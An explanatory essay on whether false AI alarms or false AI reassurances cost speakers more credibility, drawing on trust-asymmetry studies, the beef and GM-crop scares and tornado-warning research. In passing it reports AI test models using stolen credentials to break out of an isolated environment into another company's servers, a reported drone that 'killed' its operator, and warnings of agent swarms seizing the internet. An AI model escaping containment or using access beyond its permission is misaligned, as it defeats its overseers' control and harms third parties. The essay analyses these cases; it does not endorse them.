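# Asymmetric credibility costs of false AI alarms versus false reassurances

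## What are a false alarm and a false reassurance about AI?

Campaigners, researchers and sometimes AI developers (the companies that build the systems) warn that an AI system is dangerous or that something has already gone wrong with one. Developers and some officials also give assurances that a system is safe. Either kind of statement can turn out to be wrong, making it a false alarm or a false reassurance. Does someone who overstates an AI danger lose more credibility than a developer whose assurance fails, and whom do people believe the next time?

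Either error mainly damages the speaker's credibility, meaning how far an audience is willing to believe the speaker's next statement on the subject. Credibility matters most when a warning is both serious and true. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears that so many premature claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks) will lead to a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. Similarly, a developer can have a system that really is safe and find nobody willing to take the company's word for it.

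Nobody appears to have directly measured whether false alarms or false reassurances about AI damage credibility more. The available evidence is research on other hazards, such as nuclear plants and prescription drugs, and a number of individual AI cases. People use the same few terms for quite different things in those cases, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Four ways a judgement can come out

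Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, took their vocabulary from experiments on perception. A person sits in a pitch-black room and says whether a tiny light has come on. Either there was a light or there wasn't, and the person answers yes or no, which gives four possible outcomes. The same four arise when an expert judges a danger. Suppose a tester has to decide whether an AI coding assistant leaks its users' passwords (an invented case):

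| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tester judges "dangerous" | Hit: the tester reports a leak, and engineers find users' passwords in other people's sessions. | False alarm: the tester reports a leak, but the "passwords" turn out to be strings that the model made up. |
| Tester judges "safe" | Miss: the tester finds no leak, and a month later strangers are logging in to users' accounts. | All clear: the tester finds no leak, and years of use turn up none. |

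A miss becomes a false reassurance when someone states it publicly as an assurance and events then contradict it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the test began in a supposedly "highly isolated" environment. This was a miss because somebody had wrongly judged the isolation good enough. It would count as a false reassurance only if the company had told outsiders beforehand that models could not escape such tests.

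Testers usually have evidence that makes a danger more or less likely, and they must choose how likely it has to be before they speak up. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) describes most warning systems as turning a continuous measure into a yes or no, using a threshold that somebody has to set. A lower threshold means fewer misses and, unless the evidence improves, more false alarms. People who tire of false alarms can turn the warnings off altogether. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, the crew had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at three in the morning. Ugarov et al. think this may have added to the deaths.

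Response bias is a person's tendency to assume danger or safety when unsure. An audience may care about this bias as much as about the person's accuracy. Eiser and White suspected that patients would more readily forgive a doctor who mistook a benign growth for cancer than one who overlooked a real cancer. They didn't think this held everywhere. A legal system that presumes innocence, for example, accepts misses (guilty people who go free) to avoid false alarms (innocent people in prison).

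In *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, White and Johnson (2010) tested the idea that people judge hazard managers on three things: how well they tell safe from dangerous, which way they lean when unsure, and how open they are about what happened. An error is open if the speaker admits it and closed if the speaker hides it or plays it down. Bad news generally lowers trust more than comparable good news raises it, but in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) found that an open false alarm raised trust.

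### What people call crying wolf

The table works well when the question is whether a coding assistant leaks, because engineers can eventually check. Arguments about AI are harder to classify because critics use "crying wolf" to mean at least four different things, some of which aren't errors.

The plainest kind of false alarm is a false report that something happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulation in which an AI-powered drone "killed" its own operator. The story spread widely online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton then admitted he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment the Air Force had never run. This was easy to identify as a false alarm because the simulation either took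 place or it didn't.

An exaggerated account of a real event is harder to identify. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks (break-ins where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment) in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management. The attacks were real, but security specialists saw no proof of the share attributed to AI, and the school withdrew the paper after their criticism, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported.

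The Hugging Face break-in may belong here too, depending on how it is described. The strong version is "Rogue AI broke free". In a weaker version, a company asked its models to practise advanced attacks, reduced their guardrails and contained them poorly. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) mentions observers who pointed to the disabled guardrails. Within days of the disclosure, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported doubts about the company's own account. In both versions, the models got into another company's servers, but the versions differ on how much the episode reveals about AI escaping control. Developers can overclaim on that point as easily as campaigners, and going beyond the evidence is overclaiming even if the speaker believes the claim.

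Critics also apply the phrase to honest warnings of unlikely dangers that haven't come about. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article on the site of the campaign group Pull the Plug, lists years of warnings from the AI industry about lost jobs, extinction and loss of control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." One of the targets is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone in roughly the next ten years at 10%. But if that estimate is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that this won't happen, and the ten years have barely begun. People who honestly warn of unlikely dangers should expect to look wrong most of the time. Jones also objects that the warners offer little evidence and no clear account of how the catastrophe would come about, which is a better complaint because it has force now, whatever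 happens later.

Warnings can also be conditional. In September 2026, ABC7 reported, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months, if companies did not spend longer on safeguards. If companies do spend longer and no swarm seizes the internet, some people will say Amodei was wrong and others that the warning worked. A year without a takeover won't be enough to show who is right. Something similar happened with the Year 2000 computer bug. Programmers spent years repairing the way old software stored dates, very little broke, and many people now remember it as a panic.

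Critics sometimes treat a proposed rule as if it were a prediction. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter gave no date for any catastrophe, so the fact that the world has survived GPT-4's successors doesn't refute it. Similarly, people propose fire regulations for buildings that will probably never burn. But someone who wants strict controls on every model above a certain size is implying that models of that size are risky enough to justify the controls. If hundreds of such models turn out to be harmless, the judgement behind the rule looks poor. That is a fair criticism of the proposer's threshold, but a much milder one than saying the proposer predicted a disaster that never came.

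### Lies and honest mistakes

The boy who cried wolf in Aesop's fable knew there was no wolf and repeatedly tricked the villagers for fun. The Greek version ends with the moral that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. People now accuse someone of crying wolf for any alarm that comes to nothing, including one the speaker sincerely believed.

A listener has good reason to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. A lie casts doubt on everything else the speaker says, because the speaker was willing to deceive. An honest mistake mostly shows that the speaker has poor information or a low threshold for alarm, and a listener can allow for that. Many cases fall in between, since a speaker may not bother to check a claim or may have an interest in believing it. Executives of the security company Safe Security helped write the withdrawn ransomware paper, and a frightening figure might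 well help such a company sell its products, but this doesn't show that anyone knew the figure was wrong.

Accusations of deceit are common in the AI debate. President Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes the warnings of AI executives as having been as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. If Alexander has the history right, this is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but no evidence that they are correct. People tend to confuse sincerity with correctness when they argue about who raised a false alarm.

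False reassurances can also be lies or honest mistakes. A developer who knows of a flaw and calls the system safe is lying, while one who tested carefully and missed the flaw has made an honest mistake. Outsiders often can't tell which happened because the developer holds the test results.

### "Safe", "fixed" and "far off"

"This system is safe" is the broadest assurance and the easiest to disprove, because it covers every user and every use, so one bad enough incident contradicts it. Developers usually respond that "safe" meant only "safe enough". Whether that defence is fair depends on what they said at the time.

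"The problem is fixed" is a narrower claim, because it refers to a known fault that anyone with access can try to reproduce. Developers tend to hedge such assurances. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had put stronger safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could help make weapons. It added that risks would rise as models became more capable unless developers and "society's defenders" acted. This warning makes the statement hard to prove false but also less reassuring, which is presumably the right choice for a company that isn't sure.

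"This capability is far off" is a forecast about the whole field, so no one company's tests can settle it. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, calls the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Like an undated warning, this claim can't be tested until people agree on what would count as AGI and how soon "imminent" is. A dated claim about one ability is far easier to score. It can also do more practical harm than its modest tone suggests, since a government that believes a capability is ten years away will not prepare for it this year.

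### Speakers, audiences and prices

Campaigners have the simplest position because their job is to warn. The British non-profit ControlAI pays popular video makers to carry its message, with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one such collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. If a claim in one of those videos proves false, both the video maker and the campaigner lose credibility. Independent researchers argue on both sides. Journalists and officials mostly pass on what others have found, though an error can also start with an official, as it did with Hamilton's drone.

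AI developers are unusual in that they now issue both warnings and reassurances. During September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. In the same weeks, OpenAI pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models, and a spokesperson said that people want to know AI is "being developed safely". Eiser and White remarked that the public is likely to see a company that profits from a product as biased towards supporting it. That bias is a reason to trust the company's reassurances less. It should make the company's warnings more credible, since the company seems to be speaking against its own interest, but only if listeners don't suspect a hidden gain, as many do. ABC News reported that both companies were moving towards stock market listings and wanted a say in the rules that would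 govern them.

Credibility depends on the audience as much as on the speaker. A speaker can lose it with one audience and keep it with another, so a claim of "lost credibility" means little unless it specifies the audience. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public call for a pause, his post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), whereas a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million in May 2024. Views measure attention, though, and some viewers no doubt dismissed the warning. Policymakers can react quite differently from the public. That same month, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attributed the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Specialists, a third audience, don't simply side with or against the alarm. Security experts harshly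 criticized the ransomware paper, yet in a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

A speaker who raises a false alarm or gives a false reassurance can lose other things besides belief. The speaker can lose influence, as when officials stop returning calls. A court or regulator can penalise a company for misleading claims about a product, and customers or investors can leave. Some of these losses can happen without the others. A developer might lose the public's belief and keep its customers, who find the product useful whatever they think of the company's promises. A campaign group has few customers, so nearly all of its losses are in belief and influence. Comparing a company's fine with a campaigner's ruined reputation therefore doesn't show which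 error damaged credibility more. An error can also reduce trust in people who didn't make it. When Eiser and White told participants about a doctor who had wrongly judged a situation safe, trust fell in that doctor and, by somewhat less, in doctors generally.

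## Is trust lost faster than it is built, and which mistakes lose it?

Much of the research on how people lose trust in those who manage dangers began with nuclear power. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) reported a study in which 103 students read 45 short, invented news items about a nuclear plant, some good (careful training, tidy records) and some bad. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. In one of several matched pairs, 50.0% of the students rated the effect 6 or 7 when people living near the plant had worse health than average, compared with 18.3% when they had better health than average.

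Slovic wrote that trust usually grows slowly, but "it can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or ...". He called this trust asymmetry and gave four reasons for it. First, bad events are easier to notice, because an accident has a date and a place, while nobody can say how many good events a safe day at a power plant contains. Second, people give bad events more weight even when they notice both kinds. Third, they find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Fourth, distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid it and put the worst interpretation on whatever it does next.

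The extra credibility of bad news helps people who give warnings. In Slovic's example, people generally had little faith in animal tests as a guide to human health, but they took a test seriously if it found that a chemical caused cancer in animals. Eiser and White recount a similar finding from 2001 by Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich, who showed people either a message saying that a food colouring was harmful or one saying that it was safe. On average, people trusted the warning more. Suppose a campaigner says that a new AI model could help someone build a weapon, its developer says that it couldn't, and a listener knows nothing else about either of them. On this evidence, the listener will lean towards the campaigner.

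This advantage exists before anyone knows who is right, so we can't infer from it what happens to the campaigner if the claim turns out to be false. Slovic compared good news with bad news, but a false alarm and a failed assurance are both bad news about the speaker, so trust asymmetry can't show which loses more trust. It does suggest that either speaker will need more than one later success to make up for the mistake.

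### How general is the asymmetry?

Slovic reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers, which could have exaggerated the gap. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalyzed the data using every answer, on a scale from -7 to +7. The gap remained, with bad items lowering trust by 4.73 on average and good items raising it by 3.07.

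Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of items. The bad list includes drunk employees and falsified records, and nothing on the good list is as remarkable. (The weakest good item was that the plant gave to local charities.) The matched pairs are therefore better evidence than the averages. The students also seem to have minded dishonesty a good deal more than danger. Falsified records, a covered-up problem and a lie to the government were among the most damaging of the bad items, while a serious accident that the managers brought under control was among the least damaging.

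White and Eiser also separated the items about single events from those about general policies, such as the careful selection and training of staff. The asymmetry was much larger for events:

| | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's data | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Policies, Slovic's data | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, new study | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policies, new study | 1.69 | 1.68 |

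The new study used a shorter scale, from -3 to +3, so its numbers are smaller. It found no asymmetry for policies, even for nuclear power. If this carries over to AI, a developer would gain more trust by committing to let outsiders test every model than by announcing that one model had passed a test. But the study was small; the statistics for its nuclear items imply 36 participants.

The same study found the reverse asymmetry for the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably than nuclear power. Eiser and White report in their working paper that good news in general moved trust more than bad news did, but in the abstract of the published article they claim this only for policies. The narrower claim is safer to rely on. Either way, people don't seem to always give bad news more weight, though they did for an industry they already feared.

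Several studies support this reading. White and three colleagues repeated the food-colouring test in 2003 and found that bad news had the larger effect only among people who already disliked colourings. For vitamins, which most people like, good news tended to have the larger effect. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues surveyed people about the nuclear and food industries in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002). Those who already distrusted an industry trusted it less after any news, good or bad. People with little trust in the nuclear industry saw good news about it as less positive than other people did, and they found bad news more informative than good.

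Real disasters may change attitudes less than one would expect. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, then contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away. People's earlier attitudes were the best predictor of their attitudes after the accident.

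Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Participants with clear views for or against it mostly interpreted events to fit those views. But the people in the middle still gave bad news more weight than good, so prior attitudes don't explain the whole asymmetry. I think this is the most important result here for arguments about AI, because the people in the middle are the ones a speaker can still win or lose. An undecided listener may learn a lot from a failed assurance or a false alarm. One more failed assurance teaches little to someone already convinced that AI companies lie, and the same is true of one more false alarm for someone who thinks the dangers are a fantasy.

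All of these studies asked people about their own trust, and Slovic's students were also predicting how they would react to events that hadn't happened. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, avoided the need for such predictions with a randomised experiment on 1,973 people in China. Some read a news story about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed the frying oil every day. Others read about a restaurant manager who broke the safety rules by using the same oil for a long time, and a control group read neither story. Everyone then said how far most people in society can be trusted. The bad story lowered this trust by 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied), and the good story raised it by 0.23.

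Liang's participants were mostly young and well educated. The two stories also may not be exact opposites, since breaking the law is arguably further from normal behaviour than being unusually careful. Still, the experiment found the asymmetry outside the West and with stories that didn't involve nuclear plants. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) asked 393 student nurses about risks at work and also reported results consistent with the asymmetry.

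### Can trust come back?

Testing whether trust is lost faster than it is built requires tracking it over time, but most of these studies measured the effect of a single piece of news. Surveys repeated over several years are a better test. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) looked at Britain during a period when official reassurances came into doubt. Vets had found mad cow disease in British cattle in 1986, and for years the government and the beef industry told the public there was no risk to people. In March 1996, the government announced that scientists had found a new variant of a fatal human brain disease in ten young people and couldn't rule out a link with infected beef. Consumption of British beef fell by 40%.

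A series of scares about genetically modified crops followed. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had damaged the organs of laboratory rats. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from modified maize could harm monarch butterflies. In 2000 news broke that British farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved modified seed on as many as 600 farms. By Slovic's account, trust in the people responsible for biotechnology should have collapsed and then recovered slowly, if at all.

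British trust in the organizations that developed or controlled biotechnology fell in the late 1990s but recovered quickly. James and Marks used European Commission surveys to measure the share of British respondents who had confidence in the industry, universities and government bodies involved. The share fell from 40.19% in 1996 to 34.39% in 1999, then rose to 50.30% by 2002. Trust in each of the three groups followed the same pattern.

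James and Marks suggest that people who knew more science were less prone to the asymmetry. I think a simpler explanation is at least as likely: trust recovered because the feared harm from biotechnology didn't arrive and press coverage became more favourable after 1999. If so, the recovery shows that trust can return after warnings that mostly didn't come true. It is weaker evidence about a reassurance that ended in deaths, because the surveys asked about biotechnology, not the officials who had vouched for beef. The 1996 figure also isn't a reliable baseline, because the beef announcement came that year.

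The surveys also don't show how these warnings affected the people who gave them. Pusztai's research institute suspended him, barred him from talking to the press for almost four months and eventually forced him to retire, ending his 35-year career. Mainstream scientific societies generally rejected his potato study, although *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published it. Later field studies didn't confirm the danger to butterflies. Public trust in the managers of biotechnology still fell during the years when these warnings made the news. The surveys can't prove that the warnings caused the fall, but it seems possible for an alarm to ruin the career of the person who raises it and still reduce trust in the people it accuses.

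### Which mistakes cost the most?

Eiser and White designed their intuitive detection theorist model to compare one mistake with another. Their idea was that ordinary people score experts much as an experimenter scores someone looking for a faint light in a dark room, without using the technical terms. The model makes three predictions about a person who manages a hazard:

- Trust rises more, or falls less, after a correct judgement than after a wrong one.
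- Trust rises more, or falls less, after a judgement of "dangerous" than after a judgement of "safe".
- Trust rises more, or falls less, when the manager is open about what happened.

These match three qualities that earlier researchers found people look for in an expert: knowledge, care for the public and honesty. Care explains how a mistake could raise trust. A false alarm is evidence that a manager's knowledge or equipment is poor, but also that the manager would rather be embarrassed than let someone get hurt.

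White and Eiser tested the predictions using the nuclear plant example again, with 64 participants, judging by the reported statistics. Each participant read descriptions of eight events, an open and a closed version of each outcome (hit, miss, false alarm and all clear), and said how each would change their trust in the plant's managers. In the open false alarm, the managers shut down the plant and warned local residents about an incident, but the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. In the closed one, they evacuated employees because of a suspected fire and didn't tell local residents once they knew there was no fire. In the open miss, the managers publicly admitted that they had been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic leak.

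The average changes in trust were:

| What the researchers compared | More favourable result | Less favourable result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" against "safe" | +0.37 | about -0.95 | 1.32 |
| Open against closed | +0.22 | -0.80 | 1.02 |
| Correct against incorrect | -0.19 | -0.39 | 0.20 |

(The working paper prints -1.96 as the average for the "safe" judgements. That can't be right, because every participant rated all eight events and the other averages imply about -0.95. It is probably a misprint for -0.96.)

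The difference in trust between correct and incorrect judgements was small enough to be chance, while the difference between assuming danger and assuming safety was more than six times as large. The open false alarm raised trust more than the open hit did. The closed false alarm didn't lower trust, although every other closed outcome did. Trust fell heavily only after the closed miss. It fell much less after the open miss, even with a toxic leak.

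The experiment seems to show that false alarms lose less trust than misses, but participants may have been reacting to the harm as much as to the misjudgement, since a miss at a nuclear plant comes with a leak and a false alarm with some inconvenience. Many AI misses do no visible harm. For example, a developer might say that a model will refuse certain requests, then learn that a researcher got round the refusal in an afternoon, with nobody hurt. The experiment doesn't show how much trust that developer would lose.

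The managers in the open false alarm also shut down their own plant, which is expensive, so a listener can reasonably take the shutdown as a sign that they meant what they said. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer that halts its own training run because of a danger that turns out not to exist, which is much more expensive than writing an alarming post about somebody else's model.

How far the exact ranking holds up is another matter. The three effects can be added together as if each worked separately from the others. Doing this with the averages above gives the following rough estimates:

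| | Admitted | Concealed |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | +0.8 | -0.2 |
| Miss | -0.5 | -1.6 |

White and Eiser's results were more favorable to false alarms than this, since the concealed false alarm did not damage trust and the admitted one earned more trust than an admitted hit. Those extra benefits depend on the effects interacting, for example on people caring less about accuracy when the manager has assumed danger. White and Johnson later looked for such interactions in three experiments and four surveys by two research teams, but found only weak and contradictory ones. The three separate effects held up well, explaining on average 43% of the variation in people's trust, largely regardless of the hazard or the method.

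I would put more weight on the rough table than on the surprising claim that a mistaken alarm earns more trust than a correct one. In both, a concealed miss is the worst mistake and an admitted false alarm is the least bad. But 43% leaves more than half of the differences unexplained. Surveys also make it hard to tell cause from effect, since people who already trust a manager may decide for that reason that the manager is competent and honest.

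After a mistake, a speaker can still control how open to be about it. The model predicts that OpenAI lost less trust by disclosing the Hugging Face break-in than it would have if it had kept quiet and Hugging Face had exposed it. But listeners who doubt OpenAI's account may react as if it had concealed the error. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a confession they only partly believe.

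### When a false alarm kills someone

At the nuclear plant, assuming danger was the cautious choice. Eiser and White expected different results where a false alarm does serious harm, and they planned to test this with police officers who have to decide whether to shoot a suspected suicide bomber. In that situation, a false alarm means killing an innocent person, and a miss means not shooting someone who is armed.

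White, Cohrs and Göritz (2008), in *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, gave 1,153 people from the general population scenarios about a police officer confronting a suspected terrorist. They varied whether the suspect was armed, whether the officer fired and how bad the outcome was. The suspect had a bomb in some versions and only a knife in others, and in some the police also killed a child standing nearby.

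This time, people trusted officers more when they made the right decision. They still trusted officers more for shooting than for holding back, but the strength of this preference for assuming danger depended on what was at stake. That suggests people were weighing how much harm each error could do rather than simply rewarding action.

The effect of an error on trust also depended on who was judging it. White and colleagues used a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures attitudes to authority and order, as a sign of how tough a response to terrorism people wanted. Among people who scored high, trust was positive even when the police had shot an unarmed suspect by mistake. Among people who scored low, officers lost no trust for failing to prevent a minor attack, even though civilians had died in it.

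False alarms about AI can resemble either case. If a laboratory delays a release by two weeks because of a faulty test, the false alarm is like the one at the nuclear plant. If a government bans a useful medical system because of a danger that didn't exist, patients may suffer, and the people who called for the ban are more like the officer who fired. People who already want strict control of AI will probably forgive either mistake more easily than those who don't. This is an inference from the police study, which was not about AI, but it fits what the studies of prior attitudes found.

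### From one doctor to all doctors

In a second experiment, White and Eiser tested whether one person's mistake damages trust in others who do the same job. Participants first rated how much they trusted doctors, nuclear plant managers and computer support staff in general. They then read about particular people in these jobs who had made correct or incorrect judgements, and at the end rated the whole group again. The drop in trust in doctors generally after one doctor's mistaken "safe" remained when the researchers allowed for how much each participant had trusted doctors beforehand.

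Eiser and White argue that people trust a doctor they have never met because they trust the system that trains and licenses doctors, so one doctor's serious mistake is also a small piece of evidence about that system. Liang's results suggest that the loss of trust can spread further, since a story about one careless restaurant manager lowered people's trust in society at large.

Something similar may happen with AI systems themselves. The closest test is *The AI Double Standard* (2024), which reports two experiments on what people think after a chatbot or a human assistant does something immoral. In the first, with 720 participants, one immoral act made people think worse of the assistant and of all assistants of that kind, whether human or chatbot. Together, the experiments suggested that people judge AIs more harshly than humans after one of them misbehaves. But they didn't test reactions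 to a developer's claims about a chatbot, so they don't show whether one company's failed assurance makes people doubt the next company's.

I expect one AI developer's mistake to reduce trust in the others, because most people can't tell developers apart in any detail and know them mainly as "AI companies". Similarly, if one campaign group makes a false claim about a rogue AI, listeners may lose trust in careful researchers who never repeated it. A speaker has less reason to avoid errors when others share the loss of trust, so the careful people on each side have an interest in correcting the careless ones.

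### Plant managers are not campaigners

The participants in the nuclear experiment judged people who were in charge of a hazard. An AI developer is in roughly that position, so the results apply fairly well to developers, but much less well to campaigners, journalists and outside researchers. A plant manager has a duty to look for danger and the power to act on it, and nobody would think the manager enjoys shutting down the plant. When the alarm turns out to be false, the natural explanation is that the manager was being careful.

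Critics can say that a campaigner raised a false alarm to attract donations or attention. If listeners believe this, they will no longer see the mistake as a sign of care, which was what made it forgivable. I'd guess that a campaigner who seems to gain nothing would get some of the benefit the plant managers got, while one who seems to profit would get little or none. As far as I know, nobody has tested this in an experiment.

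The kind of error matters too. The plant's false alarms began with a faulty sensor and a suspected fire, and anyone might have reacted as the managers did. Colonel Hamilton also admitted a false alarm, but he had described a drone simulation that never took place. That is not much like misreading a sensor, and I wouldn't expect an audience to admire his caution. Participants in the experiments were also told who had been wrong, whereas the two sides in an argument about AI may never agree on that.

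Speakers also start from different levels of trust. Eiser and White's surveys, on mobile phones and on building on old industrial land, fitted the usual pattern in which people trust scientists and doctors a good deal and business and government less. Listeners who already trust a source can explain away a mistake as an exception. An independent scientist therefore gets more of this protection than a company that few people trusted, but also has more trust to lose.

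Finally, the nuclear experiment measured the effect of only one event at a time. Eiser and White pointed out that people might tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

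## Do people stop listening after repeated false alarms or failed reassurances?

Weather forecasters have much more experience of repeated error than anyone in the AI debate. Between 2009 and 2014, 74% of tornado warnings in the United States were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, counts one as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires.

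Many forecasters fear a cry-wolf effect, in which people believe or respond to warnings less after earlier false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelling them. Every false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The effect has been much harder to establish outside the laboratory, partly because believing a warning is different from acting on it.

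### Four studies of tornado warnings

If people ignore warnings in places where false alarms are common, tornadoes should kill more people there. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this pattern in records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In a regression that held other factors constant, when the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

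These are large effects. Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties simply by warning more readily and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less readily to avoid them. But they counted deaths and injuries and had no record of who heard a warning and ignored it, so the idea that false alarms led people to ignore later warnings is an inference.

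Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to ask people how accurate they thought their tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service, and what they would do if they received a particular warning. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. The researchers also compared the answers with the official archive of warnings and tornadoes, and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected what had happened near them.

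In this survey, people who believed that the service missed more tornadoes also trusted it less and were less inclined to obey its next warning, just as with false alarms. The survey's main weakness is that the warning was hypothetical, and it is easier to say you would go down to the basement than to do it.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a month of each of 17 weather events, most of which had produced tornadoes. In 804 interviews, they asked what people had actually done when the warning came and how often false alarms happened in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Almost 65% answered 1 or 2 on that scale, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings had been false.

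A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had, once the researchers allowed for other factors. People who trusted local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms. The actual rate, but not the perceived rate, predicted whether people had taken protective action or sheltered. The study's figures imply that when the actual rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

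It is odd that false alarms would change people's behaviour without people noticing them, though perhaps people form habits without keeping count. The 804 people lived in only 17 places, so there were at most 17 false-alarm rates to compare, and any other difference between those places could have produced the result. Only 11% of the sample responded, and 31% of respondents were over 65, more than twice the share in the counties as a whole. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged significant caution.

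*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used a much larger sample of 4,162 people, across four surveys in the southeastern United States. People again thought their warnings were more accurate than they were, and perceived false-alarm rates did not correlate with the real rates in their counties. But this time, neither the real rates nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

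### Why the studies disagree

The four studies measured both false alarms and responses in different ways:

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Did false alarms go with a weaker response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official record | Deaths and injuries | Yes, by inference |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Answers about an imagined warning | Yes, through lower trust |
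| Trainor and colleagues | Both | Recent behaviour, as people reported it | Yes for the official record, no for impressions |
| Lim and colleagues | Both | Answers about taking shelter | No for the official record, the reverse for impressions |

The gap between real and perceived false alarm rates explains much of the conflict. Nobody tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false, so people have to judge from what they see. Someone who watched hail smash a greenhouse may feel that the warning was right, even if it officially counts as a false alarm. Someone 15 kilometres from a real tornado may see only rain and think the warning was a false alarm.

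People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some mentioned lies. Forecasters would count both as false alarms, but someone who thinks the forecaster was lying has a much better reason to stop listening.

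Stated trust is also not the same as behaviour. Trust predicted what people said they would do in the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, but it did not predict what people had done in Trainor's study. Having children at home and a family emergency plan were better predictors. This makes sense, since a parent who has little faith in the forecaster may still bring the children to the basement because it takes only a few minutes.

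Counties with many false alarms also differ from other counties in their storms, housing and wealth, any of which could affect who shelters and who dies. Larger surveys of the same kind won't solve this problem, but an experiment can avoid it by randomly assigning people to different false-alarm rates.

### Salting the roads

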